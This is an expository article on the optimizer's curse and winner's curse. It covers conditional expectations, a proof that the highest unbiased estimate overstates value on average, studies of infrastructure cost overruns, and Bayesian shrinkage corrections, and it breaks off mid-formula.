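# Why a chosen or recommended option is worth something other than the average: conditional expectations and the winner's curse

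## The average option and the chosen option

People who choose among several options, such as job candidates, investment projects or drugs for further testing, usually estimate the value of each and take the one that looks best. On average, the chosen option is worth more than one taken at random, because the estimates carry some information, but less than its own estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen when errors make it look better than it is. Economists and decision analysts call this shortfall the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, among other names. The same reasoning applies to recommended options, since whoever recommends one has already passed over others.

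Both effects come from one piece of elementary probability: the average over part of a group can differ from the average over the whole.

### Values, estimates and averages

The true value of an option is what it would be worth on average if somebody carried it out. Nobody knows this value when choosing. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, treat it as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A company may pay consultants $50,000 for an estimate when the exact answer would cost millions. The estimate equals the true value plus an error.

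An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero for each option, whatever that option's true value. An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too high as often as it reads five kilos too low.

The expectation of a quantity X, written E[X], is its average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For one roll of a fair die, it is 3.5. A conditional expectation, written E[X | S], is the average over only the cases where an event S occurs. If S is "the roll is even", the remaining cases are 2, 4 and 6, and the average rises to 4. If S is "the roll happens on a Tuesday", the average stays at 3.5.

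The law of total expectation ties the two kinds of average together:

E[X] = P(S) · E[X | S] + P(not S) · E[X | not S]

Here P(S) is the probability of S. The overall average combines the average inside the selected part with the average outside it, weighted by the size of each. For the die, half of 4 plus half of 3 gives 3.5. So if the selected cases average more than the whole, the rest must average less, and the selected average matches the overall one only when selection is unrelated to the quantity. "Unrelated" here means only that the selection does not favor high or low values on balance. Someone who keeps only the ones and the sixes is selecting by the number rolled, but the average of what they keep is still 3.5 because the rule favors high and low rolls equally.

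A second formula measures the tilt:

E[X | S] − E[X] = Cov(X, 1_S) / P(S)

The marker 1_S equals 1 when a case passes the filter and 0 when it does not. Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. Rejected cases contribute nothing to the average of X times the marker, so that average is P(S) · E[X | S]. Subtracting P(S) · E[X] gives the covariance, and dividing by P(S) then gives the gap between the selected average and the overall average. The gap grows with the covariance between selection and X and, for a given covariance, is larger when selection is rarer. For the even rolls, the covariance is 0.25 and the probability is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5, the difference between 4 and 3.5.

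Survey statisticians know this formula well, because people who answer a survey are a selected group. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces a version of it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954 and stresses that it is exact. It requires no assumptions about probabilities or the shape of the data, because one side is only a rearrangement of the other. Meng then splits the gap into three factors: the correlation between X and selection (covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1), the standard deviation of X (a measure of how far X typically is from its average), and √((1 − f)/f), where f is the fraction selected. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of survey methods for handling such selection, describes the correlation as the only one of the three that an analyst can control.

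Even a very small correlation can make an estimate much less accurate. From a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, 2.3 million self-reports would estimate Trump's vote share no better than a random sample of about 400 people.

Meng applies the formula on the assumption that the recorded values are correct and that the only problem is whose values were recorded. Someone choosing among options also has to deal with errors in the recorded values, which are estimates. Those errors affect which option is chosen, so the formula has to be applied twice, once to the true values and once to the errors.

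### Ten options, one choice

Suppose there are ten options. Their true values come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that about two thirds of options lie between −1 and 1. An option at 0 is ordinary, which need not mean worthless. Each option gets one estimate, whose error comes independently from a bell curve of the same shape, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are unbiased, but the noise in them is as large as the real differences between options. The chooser takes the option with the highest estimate. Over many repetitions, with fresh options and fresh errors each time, the averages are these:

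| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| True value of an option picked at random | 0 |
| True value of the option with the highest estimate | 1.09 |
| True value of the option that is really best | 1.54 |
| Estimate of the option with the highest estimate | 2.18 |

The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces a table of Smith and Winkler's containing this figure in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The ten true values are draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the best of them averages 1.54. Each estimate is a true value plus an independent error, also with standard deviation 1. The squares of the two standard deviations add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest estimate averages 1.54 times 1.41, or 2.18.

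That leaves 1.09, which follows from symmetry. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, and here the two have the same distribution. A high total is no more likely to come from one than from the other, so on average each contributes half of the winning estimate of 2.18.

In the covariance formula, each option has a one-in-ten chance of selection, and the covariance between its true value and its selection is 0.109. Dividing this covariance by 0.1 gives 1.09. The same calculation applies to the errors, which average 1.09 over the winners but zero over all ten options if the estimates are unbiased.

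Even if every option's estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate can be wrong on average, because the errors affect which option is chosen. This is consistent with the law of total expectation. The winner's average error of 1.09 is cancelled by the errors of the nine losers, which average about −0.12 each. One reader, commenting on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), admits to having been confused for a long while because the effect seemed to break that law. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) write in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment* that an option picked at random from a set of unbiased estimates brings no surprise on average, while the top-rated one brings disappointment.

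In the table, selection raises true value above the average, giving the chooser 1.09 where a random pick would give 0. But the winning estimate overstates what the chooser gets by another 1.09. Someone who treats the chosen option as typical therefore underestimates its value by as much as someone who takes its estimate at face value overestimates it.

Those two mistakes are the same size only because of how this example is set up. Noisier measurement raises the winning estimate and lowers the true value of the chosen option. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles and nothing else changes, the winning estimate rises to about 3.44 and the true value falls to about 0.69.

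Picking the highest estimate is still sensible. With ten options that look alike beforehand and estimates that are equally noisy, no other rule does better on average. The chosen option's true value averages 1.09, compared with 1.54 for the truly best option. This gap is called regret, and only better information would close it. Gelman's post makes the same point about the winner's curse in general, that the decisions are fine but the forecast of how well they will turn out is too optimistic.

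People disappointed by a result tend to look for someone to blame. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, cites a survey of financial officers at large American firms in which 80% thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of those surveyed, 37% blamed intent and 36% blamed inexperience. Some of them were surely right, but even honest and competent forecasts would look too high if judged only on the projects that went ahead.

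Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to separate the two causes. They studied 5,610 decisions about transportation infrastructure projects from 2000 to 2014, with a total cost overrun of $2.77 billion, and attributed only about 24% of the overrun to estimates that were too low across the board and the rest to selection. The split depends on a statistical model, since nobody learns what the rejected alternatives would have cost. If the split is roughly right, training or penalties aimed at optimistic estimators would have left most of the overrun in place.

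### Regression to the mean

Much of this is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. Rasmusen gives the example of a manager whose staff report on new projects. A project can look excellent because it is excellent or because the error in the report happened to be positive, and a high report makes both more likely. If the staff measured the same project again, with an independent error, the second figure would probably be lower than the first. It would still tend to be above the average for all projects, because part of the first result reflected the project's real quality. In the ten-option example, a second measurement of the winner would average 1.09.

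Regression to the mean also affects low estimates. On average, the option with the lowest of the ten estimates scores −2.18 and is worth −1.09, so it is better than it looks. But nobody carries out that option, so decision makers see only the disappointments that regression to the mean produces.

The optimizer's curse and regression to the mean are closely related, and they give the same numbers in the ten-option example. But regression to the mean requires a population of options, with a mean for the estimates to fall back toward, and it can fail for unusual populations. Rasmusen describes a lopsided population whose most common value lies above its mean. A fairly precise estimate slightly above that mean is too low on average. The optimizer's curse does not require a population. It holds on average for any fixed list of true values, even if they are all the same. In Smith and Winkler's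 simplest case, three options are each worth exactly zero, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then too high by 0.85 on average.

### How the idea got its names

The name "winner's curse" comes from the oil business. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of Atlantic Richfield (Arco) published an article on bidding for drilling rights. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which the company had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. They had also noticed that the whole industry was earning little in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, quotes their statement that, leaving aside the cheap land from before 1950, the Gulf had paid off at "something less than the local credit union."

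Their explanation was a selection effect. A company tends to win the tracts it overvalues and lose the ones it undervalues, so its estimates can be right on average over all the tracts it bids on but too high on the ones it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 article in the journal *Operations Research*, examined this hypothesis with a formal model and found that it held much more generally than the three had proposed.

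The phrase has since gained several meanings. Thaler distinguishes winners who lose money from winners who get less than they estimated but may still make a profit. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, reserve the term for bidders who lose money because they fail to allow for the selection effect. They complain that many theorists use it for the difference between the expected value given that one has won and the expected value before one knows, even when bidders fully allow for that difference. Thaler's milder version, in which the prize is worth less than the winner estimated, is closest to the ten-option example.

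The effect also occurs without rival bidders. In 1974 Keith Brown described it for a single firm choosing which investment projects to fund. If the firm considers many projects and accepts a few, the accepted ones will tend to earn less than projected, even when the projections are unbiased over the full set. A decade later J. Richard Harrison and James March called the difference between a decision's actual and expected results "postdecision surprise". They showed that the surprise tends to be unpleasant when uncertainty is great or there are many alternatives. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its eventual hire will be, but the more likely that hire is to fall short of its expectations.

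Smith and Winkler introduced the term "optimizer's curse" in 2006 for the general case of ranking alternatives by estimated value and choosing the top one. They argued that their own field, decision analysis, had not properly understood the effect, and that it might help explain why executives distrust analysts' numbers. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, working independently, published "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" on the same problem a year later. By Gelman's count, other papers have cited it three times in almost twenty years, which Gelman suspects is partly because of its title.

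## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The winning estimate is too high on average even without the ten-option example's assumptions of bell curves, independent errors and options drawn from a known population. Smith and Winkler proved that if every estimate is unbiased, the expected disappointment from taking the highest one is never negative, whatever the true values are. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö add that it is positive whenever there is some chance of picking an option that is not the best.

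### The proof

Let t_i be the true value of option i and v_i its estimate. The true values are fixed but unknown, and the estimates vary with their errors. Let b be the option that is truly best and c the chosen option, the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim gives the core of the argument in one line:

v_c − t_c ≥ v_c − t_b ≥ v_b − t_b

The left-hand side is the disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. The first step replaces t_c with t_b. Option b is the best, so t_b is at least as large as t_c, and subtracting it instead cannot increase the result. The second step replaces v_c with v_b. Option c has the highest estimate, so v_b is no larger than v_c, and the result again cannot increase. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate of the best option.

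Both inequalities hold for every possible set of estimates, so they hold on average too. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more.

The argument needs unbiasedness only in that last step, and only for option b. The conclusion would still hold if the other estimates were biased in either direction. The same step would not work for c, because the errors help determine which option c is, while b is the same option whatever the errors are.

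The two steps also show that the average disappointment is the sum of two gaps. The first, t_b − t_c, is the regret. The second, v_c − v_b, is the margin by which the winning estimate beats the estimate for the truly best option. In the ten-option example, the regret averages 0.45 (1.54 less 1.09) and the margin averages 0.64 (2.18 less 1.54), for a total disappointment of 1.09.

The proof holds even if the errors are dependent, do not follow a bell curve or are larger for some options than for others. Errors are often dependent in practice, for instance when several computer models are scored on the same test. For that case, *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that the winning model's score overstates its true performance on average.

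### How large the gap is

The theorem gives the direction of the gap but not its size, which depends on the errors. The gap is simplest to calculate when all the options have the same true value and their errors are independent draws from the same distribution. The highest estimate is then the largest of n independent draws.

Let F(v) be the probability that a single estimate is at most v. The highest of n estimates is at most v only if all of them are. Since the estimates are independent, the probabilities multiply:

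P(highest estimate ≤ v) = F(v)^n

Suppose ten options have the same true value, and their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centered on that value. Any given estimate has a 16% chance of being more than one standard deviation too high. The chance that all ten avoid an error that large is only 18%, so the highest estimate is more than one standard deviation too high 82% of the time. It is too low only if all ten are too low, which happens one time in 1,024.

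Differentiating F(v)^n gives the probability density of the highest estimate, n · F(v)^(n−1) · f(v), where f is the density of a single estimate. The factor n · F(v)^(n−1) is how many times as likely a value is to occur as the highest estimate as it is to occur as an ordinary one. For ten options, it is above 1 only in roughly the top 23% of the distribution, and it approaches 10 at the top. Averaging v over the density of the highest estimate gives the expected highest estimate, and subtracting the common true value gives the expected disappointment.

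For two options there is a shortcut. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of two unbiased estimates is right on average, so the disappointment is half the expected distance, which for a bell curve comes to 1/√π, or 0.56 standard deviations. Larger numbers of options need numerical integration or simulation:

| Number of equal options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of an estimate |
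|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 15 | 1.74 |

The expected overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the estimates. If three projects are each worth $10 million and the estimates have a standard deviation of $2 million, the highest estimate will average about $11.7 million. Each extra option adds less to the overestimate than the one before. Going from one option to two adds 0.56 standard deviations, while going from ten to fifteen adds only 0.20.

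The error does not average out over many decisions. Gelman, Rogard and Lu studied decision trees in which the chooser faces a separate two-way choice in each of many situations. If the two options are always equal in value and their estimates equally noisy, each choice looks better than it is by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and so does the whole tree, however many branches it has.

In the ten-option example, the winning estimate of 2.18 is the table's 1.54 times √2, the standard deviation of the estimates. The disappointment was smaller, at 1.09, because the true values also varied, and these real differences partly decided which option won. If all ten options had been worth the same, with errors of standard deviation 1, the disappointment would have been 1.54.

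### What makes the gap smaller

Smith and Winkler call equal true values the worst case, in a sense. The chosen option's error can never exceed the largest error among all the options, and it always equals that maximum when the options are equally good. If their true values differ, a good option with a modest error can be chosen over a poor one with a large error.

To see how quickly the gap shrinks, Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The disappointment figures they printed in 2006 were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* *The Optimizer's Curse*, blamed a mistake in the simulation, which Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants had brought to their attention, and supplied new figures:

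| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment (corrected) | As printed in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes. They match the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option, whether or not the chooser picked that option, so they include the margin from the proof but leave out the regret.

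In the corrected table, the disappointment for options one standard deviation apart is still almost two thirds of what it would be for identical options, even though the chooser finds the best option nearly three times in four. Choosing the best option does not remove the disappointment, because that option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high. A reader of the original table could conclude that the effect nearly disappears at that distance.

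Errors that the options share also reduce the gap. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount d. If the errors are independent, there are four equally likely cases. Both estimates are too high in one, both are too low in another, and the remaining two have one of each. The chooser takes the higher estimate, which is too high in three cases and too low in one, so on average it is too high by d/2.

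If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen one is right on average. If the errors always disagree, one estimate is always too high and the chooser takes it, so the average overestimate is d. In general, if the two errors have correlation ρ, the average overestimate is d(1 − ρ)/2.

An error common to all the options moves every estimate by the same amount, so it does not affect which one wins. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of the oil in the ground. If that estimate is wrong, every plan is misvalued, but choosing among the plans does not favor errors in one direction. Only the part of the error specific to each option contributes to the disappointment. With bell-curve errors, the figures in the table of equal options are therefore multiplied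 by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the error variance common to all the options. When ρ is three quarters, the disappointment for ten options falls from 1.54 to 0.77.

Shared errors do not make the estimates more accurate, though. In the two-option case with perfect agreement, the chosen estimate is still wrong by d every time. The chosen option is no longer worse than its estimate on average, but it can still be worse in any single case.

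More data reduces both kinds. When each estimate is an average of independent observations, its standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. The disappointment among equal options falls at the same rate, so four times as much data halves it. The calculation by de la Pena and colleagues for equally good models with bell-curve scores gives the same rate.

### Optimism, deception or selection

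Estimates of value can also be too high, or cost estimates too low, before anyone chooses. People may be optimistic about their own proposals, or may distort the numbers to win approval. Data on completed projects show only the total error, and researchers long took it as evidence about the forecasters.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), the best-known study of this kind, compared the final construction costs of 258 transportation projects, worth $90 billion, with the forecasts at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of projects and were 28% above forecast on average across all projects. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

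Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl considered whether honest error could explain the cost overruns and rejected it for two reasons. Honest errors should scatter around zero, and these did not. Honest forecasters should also learn from experience, but overruns were no smaller at the end of a 70-year period than at the beginning, and they doubted that a whole profession could stay sincerely optimistic for that long. That left deliberate underestimation, which they called lying. They also cited earlier interviews by Wachs, in which planners, engineers and economists admitted that they had "cooked" forecasts to get projects started. They presented all this as support for their explanation, not as final proof.

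Their first reason overlooks selection, which can make honest errors lopsided among the projects that get built. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, make this objection with a model in which a project goes ahead when a noisy forecast, together with other influences on the decision, clears a threshold. The forecast needs only some influence on the decision to produce this effect.

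They state their result a little too broadly. They assume only that errors average zero across all projects. A forecaster who has already discounted the promising projects by the right amount meets that condition, yet the chosen projects do not fall short of their estimates on average. The result does hold when errors average zero for each individual project.

Eliasson and Fosgerau tested whether selection could produce cost overruns as large as the real ones. They took 461 road and rail investments that had been considered for Sweden's 2010–2021 plan, treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The average cost overrun was about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% when the standard deviation was 50%. The second result is close to the 28% that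 Flyvbjerg and colleagues had found in real projects, although the simulation included no dishonesty. A standard deviation of 50% is large, but the real overruns also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

Selection also weakens the argument from learning. Forecasters who are right on average over all candidates have no bias to unlearn, and they cannot check their forecasts for projects that were never built. Still, better methods should have made forecasts more precise, which by itself should have reduced overruns. Overruns have not shrunk, which suggests that either precision did not improve much or competition for funds became tougher.

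Dishonest forecasting and selection both predict smaller overruns for roads than for rail, so that difference does not show which one is responsible. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that road forecasts might be more honest because most American highway money goes to states by formula, so there is less to gain from a low figure. But selection is also weaker where projects do not have to compete, and weaker selection would reduce overruns too.

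Eliasson and Fosgerau agree that there is substantial evidence of deception, but they object to inferring it from the overruns alone. Working out how much each cause contributes requires information about the options that lost.

### Splitting the overrun

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö set out to measure the two contributions. They define total bias as the expected gap between the chosen option's true value and its estimate. To divide it, they imagine correcting every estimate to make it unbiased and then choosing again. The gap that remains is the selection bias, and the part the correction removed is the systematic bias.

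If four options are each worth zero, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and run 0.5 too high on average, the expected disappointment from choosing the highest estimate is 1.53. Of this, 0.5 is systematic error and 1.03 comes from selecting the highest of four estimates. With ten options, the total is 2.04, and selection accounts for 75% of it. With one option there is no selection, so all the expected disappointment is systematic.

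The split is less clear when the options' estimates differ in bias and noise, because correcting the estimates can change which option ranks highest. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct a case in which every original estimate is too high on average, yet correcting the estimates leads the chooser to worse options and increases the disappointment.

The main practical difficulty is that nobody observes the true values of rejected options. An analyst who looks only at the chosen options will see that their estimates were too high and attribute all of the disappointment to bias. In one simulation, systematic bias accounted for 44% of the disappointment, but ordinary regression on the chosen options gave an estimate of 100%.

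Vilkkumaa and Liesiö instead used the expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard method for incomplete data. It starts with a guess at the average and spread of the true values and of the errors. It uses this guess and the recorded estimates to work out what the missing true values probably were. It then refits the averages and spreads to the completed data, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change. In the same simulation, the algorithm estimated the systematic share at 49%.

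Their real data came from highway contracts awarded by California's Department of Transportation (Caltrans). Contractors submit sealed bids, and the lowest usually wins. They treat the bid as the estimate and Caltrans's final payment as the true cost. The 5,610 contracts drew 32,619 bids, with a median of five per contract. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments totaled $27.65 billion, so the overrun was $2.77 billion.

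When a contract has several bids, the differences between them could reflect real differences in cost or errors in the bids, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö therefore estimated the size and average of the errors from 131 contracts that had attracted only one bid, where choosing between bidders could not distort the result. They concluded that bids in general were too low and needed to rise by 2.7% to be unbiased.

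Raising every bid by that amount would have cut the overrun from $2.77 billion to $2.10 billion, so they attributed 24% of the overrun (95% confidence interval 0 to 45%) to systematic bias. Replacing the bids with the model's best predictions of final cost would have cut it further, to $0.25 billion. They attributed this further reduction, 67% of the original overrun, to selection and left the remaining 9% unexplained.

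### How far to trust the 24%

Even that wide interval is valid only if the model is correct. The model's weakest assumption is that the 131 single-bid contracts, about 2% of the total, are typical of the rest. A contractor who expects no rivals has little reason to bid low and hope to recover the money through later changes to the contract. If contractors lower their bids more in this way when they face competition, the true systematic share is higher than 24%.

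The figure of a quarter also depends on weighting contracts by their dollar value. The total overrun was 11.1% of the value of the winning bids, but the average contract overran by only 6.05%, so large contracts must have overrun by a higher percentage than small ones. Raising all bids by 2.7% would reduce the average overrun per contract from 6.05% to about 3.3%, removing nearly half of it instead of a quarter. If bids on large contracts were more biased than bids on small ones, a uniform 2.7% is too small a correction for the large contracts, which account for most of the money.

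The 67% figure depends on the model's assumption that rival bidders' errors are independent. But Caltrans engineers estimate the quantities of asphalt, concrete and other items, and every contractor prices the same list. If the engineers leave something out, all the bids will be too low. Such shared errors do not help one bidder beat another, so the model probably overstates the effect of selection. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö acknowledge this limitation, but they could not test the assumption with only one winner per contract.

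They also assume that the logarithms of the bids and of the errors follow bell curves, and cite two statistical tests in support, but the very small p-values they report are evidence against that assumption. With thousands of contracts, a test can reject a bell curve because of trivial departures from it. That explanation is less convincing for the 131 single-bid contracts, which they use to estimate the bias.

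Some bidders may also be dishonest even when the selection share is large, because the study defines systematic bias as bias common to all bidders. If only a few contractors deliberately bid far too low, they will tend to win, and the model will count much of the resulting overrun as selection. Penalties aimed at those contractors might then achieve more than the 24% suggests.

The study shows that selection can matter a great deal in real decisions, but it cannot settle the dispute with Flyvbjerg, because Caltrans was choosing a contractor for a road it had already decided to build. Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied forecasts that governments used to decide whether to build at all, and people who wanted the project often made those forecasts.

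The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured from. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects through successive national plans and found that costs rose by only about 7% on average between the go-ahead for construction and completion. Most of the growth came earlier, with projects becoming 28% more expensive on average when they moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, partly because their designs changed. Governments rarely dropped a project once it was in the plan, so they had usually made the real choice using the early estimates. Measuring overruns from the final go-ahead therefore misses most of the error that could have influenced that choice.

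Eliasson considers it uncontroversial that psychological and political biases exist, but thinks their share of the overruns is unknown. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had data only on projects that were built, so we cannot tell from their data how much of the 28% overrun came from bias. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö recommend that organizations keep the estimates for options they reject, along with the results of those they carry out.

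## How far to discount a high estimate

A chooser can learn from records of past options, both chosen and rejected, how much options of a given kind differ in true value and how far their estimates tend to miss. With these two facts, the chooser can correct a high estimate before acting on it. The correction uses a Bayesian method, which combines the estimate with a prior, the distribution of true values the chooser assumes before seeing any estimates.

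### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. Each estimate v is a true value t plus an independent bell-curve error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. We want E[t | v], the average true value of options whose estimate is v, which statisticians call the posterior mean.

Try a correction that keeps a fixed fraction r of the distance between the estimate and the prior mean:

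t = m + r(v − m) + remainder

The covariance between t and v is τ², because the error is unrelated to t, and the variance of v (its standard deviation squared) is τ² + σ². The covariance between the remainder and v is therefore τ² − r(τ² + σ²). Setting it to zero gives r = τ²/(τ² + σ²). In this model a remainder that is uncorrelated with the estimate is also independent of it, so it averages zero whatever the estimate is. That leaves

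E[t | v] = m + r(v − m), with r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction r is the reliability, the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between options. If a company's projects are worth $10 million on average with a standard deviation of $3 million, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of $4 million, the reliability is 9/25, or 0.36. A project with an estimate of $20 million is then worth $13.6 million on average. The same formula raises low estimates, so a project with an estimate of $5 million is worth $8.2 million on average.

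In the ten-option example, the prior mean is 0 and the true values and errors each have a standard deviation of 1, so the reliability is one half. The winning estimate averages 2.18, and the winner's true value averages half of that, 1.09. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles, the reliability falls to 0.2. The winning estimate then averages 3.44, and the winner's true value averages only 0.69.

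The number of options does not appear in the formula. The winner among 1,000 such options has an average estimate of 4.58, and halving it gives 2.29, which is again the right answer. With more options, the winning estimate tends to be higher, and the formula subtracts more from higher estimates.

### Why the disappointment disappears

Let D be everything the chooser has seen, including all the estimates, and let p_i be the posterior mean of option i given D. The chooser takes the option c with the highest p_i. D determines c, so the average true value t_c of the chosen option given D is p_c. The difference between t_c and p_c therefore averages zero for every possible D, and by the law of total expectation it averages zero overall.

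The same argument applies to any rule that uses only D, including taking the lowest p_i or the third, so the forecast is still right on average. In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines makes this point for every selection criterion. Taking the highest p_i is also the best rule, because no other choice has a larger average true value given the same data.

Someone choosing between options knows the estimates but not the true values, so the only useful kind of accuracy is being right on average given those estimates. A posterior mean has this property, whereas an unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value. Smith and Winkler call the distinction a matter of "proper conditioning".

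Shrinkage gives the right value on average for the option with the highest estimate, but it does so by underrating the options that really are outstanding. The truly best of the ten options is worth 1.54 on average, and its raw estimate averages the same, but its corrected estimate averages only 0.77.

Shrinking the estimates a second time would change nothing, because among all options with a corrected estimate of 1, the average true value is 1. This answers a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's remedy, who objected that the adjustment merely produces new estimates with the same problem.

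This assumes that the prior and the noise model are right, and it holds only on average over many decisions whose options come from that prior. The forecast can still be off for a particular list of options. If all ten options happen to be worth 0, the winning estimate averages 1.54 and the formula halves it to 0.77, which is still too high. Someone who knew that options of this kind never differ in value would use a prior with no spread and shrink every estimate to 0.

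### When the ranking changes

If all the estimates are equally noisy and all the options share one prior, the formula applies the same m and r to each, so the options stay in the same order. The correction can still matter, because the chooser can often do nothing instead. If carrying out the top option costs 1.5, an estimate of 2.18 seems to justify it, but a true value of 1.09 does not.

When estimates differ in noise, discounting them can reverse their order. Under the same prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.8, so the option's expected value is 1.6. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 has a reliability of 0.2, so that option's expected value is 0.6. The noisier estimate would have to exceed 8 to rank higher. Options from different populations can also change order, because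 their estimates shrink toward different means.

Choosing the option with the highest raw estimate favors options whose estimates are noisy. An example by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, has five actions worth $10 each, with estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of $2. Another five actions are worth −$20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100.

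The highest estimate among the five good actions averages $12.33. That is only about a third of the noisy group's standard deviation above that group's mean of −$20, so each bad action has a 62.7% chance of scoring below it. The chance that all five do is 0.627⁵, or about 10%. Someone who chooses by the raw estimates therefore takes a bad action about 90% of the time, and on average expects $99 but gets −$17. Choosing the highest estimate was the best strategy in the ten-option example, but here it does worse than picking an action at random, which gives −$5 on average.

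If the chooser's prior is a bell curve with the same mean (−$5) and standard deviation ($15) as the ten true values, the reliability is 0.98 for the accurate estimates and 0.02 for the noisy ones. An accurate estimate of $12.33 then shrinks to $12.03. A noisy estimate would have to be about $770 to shrink to the same value. That is nearly eight standard deviations of the estimate's error above the action's true value, so the chooser practically never takes a bad action.

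The forecast of $12 is still about $2 too high because the prior has the right mean and spread but the wrong shape. It treats the differences among the accurate estimates as mostly real, although all five actions are worth the same. A prior that gives each action an even chance of being worth $10 or −$20 removes this error. Under that prior, an action with an accurate estimate near $12 is almost certainly worth $10, while an action with a noisy estimate of $96, which is what the highest of the five noisy estimates averages, is worth about −$3 on average.

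The width of the prior matters far more than its shape in this example. The following figures use the bell-curve prior with its mean kept at −$5:

| Standard deviation of the prior | How often the chooser takes a bad action |
|---|---|
| $15 | almost never |
| $30 | 7% |
| $50 | 57% |
| $100 | 84% |
| No correction | 90% |

A standard deviation of $100 implies that actions worth $100 or more are fairly common, and on that assumption a noisy estimate of $96 should be taken seriously. Someone who knew little about the actions might still think $100 was the cautious choice.

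### Learning the correction from the options themselves

Few choosers know the prior in advance, but when there are many options, they can learn about it from the options' estimates. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical models, as did Gelman, Rogard and Lu. These models treat the prior's mean and spread as unknowns.

A reader's puzzle in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a small example. Ten boxes hold gold coins. The first box's label is accurate and reads 50. Each of the other nine labels gives the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but each of the nine holds 45 coins. Other readers objected that, without knowing this, they would still have had every reason to take the box marked 60.

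Whether they would depends on how much the contents of such boxes vary, which we can roughly estimate from the labels. The dice alone would give the labels a variance of 66.5. The nine labels have a variance of 71.5, so about 5 is left for real differences between boxes. The reliability is that share of the total, 5/71.5, or about 0.07. Keeping only 0.07 of the gap between 60 and the labels' average of 48.6 gives an estimate of 49.4, slightly less than the sure 50.

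Nine labels are very little data, however. The James–Stein rule, a standard correction that allows for error in the estimated variance, gives a factor of 0.30 and an estimate of 52 for the same box. The two calculations lead to different choices of box, and only data from more boxes of the same kind could show which to take.

With thousands of options, it is possible to do without a bell-curve prior altogether. The tool is Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins reported in 1956:

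E[t | v] = v + σ² · d/dv log f(v)

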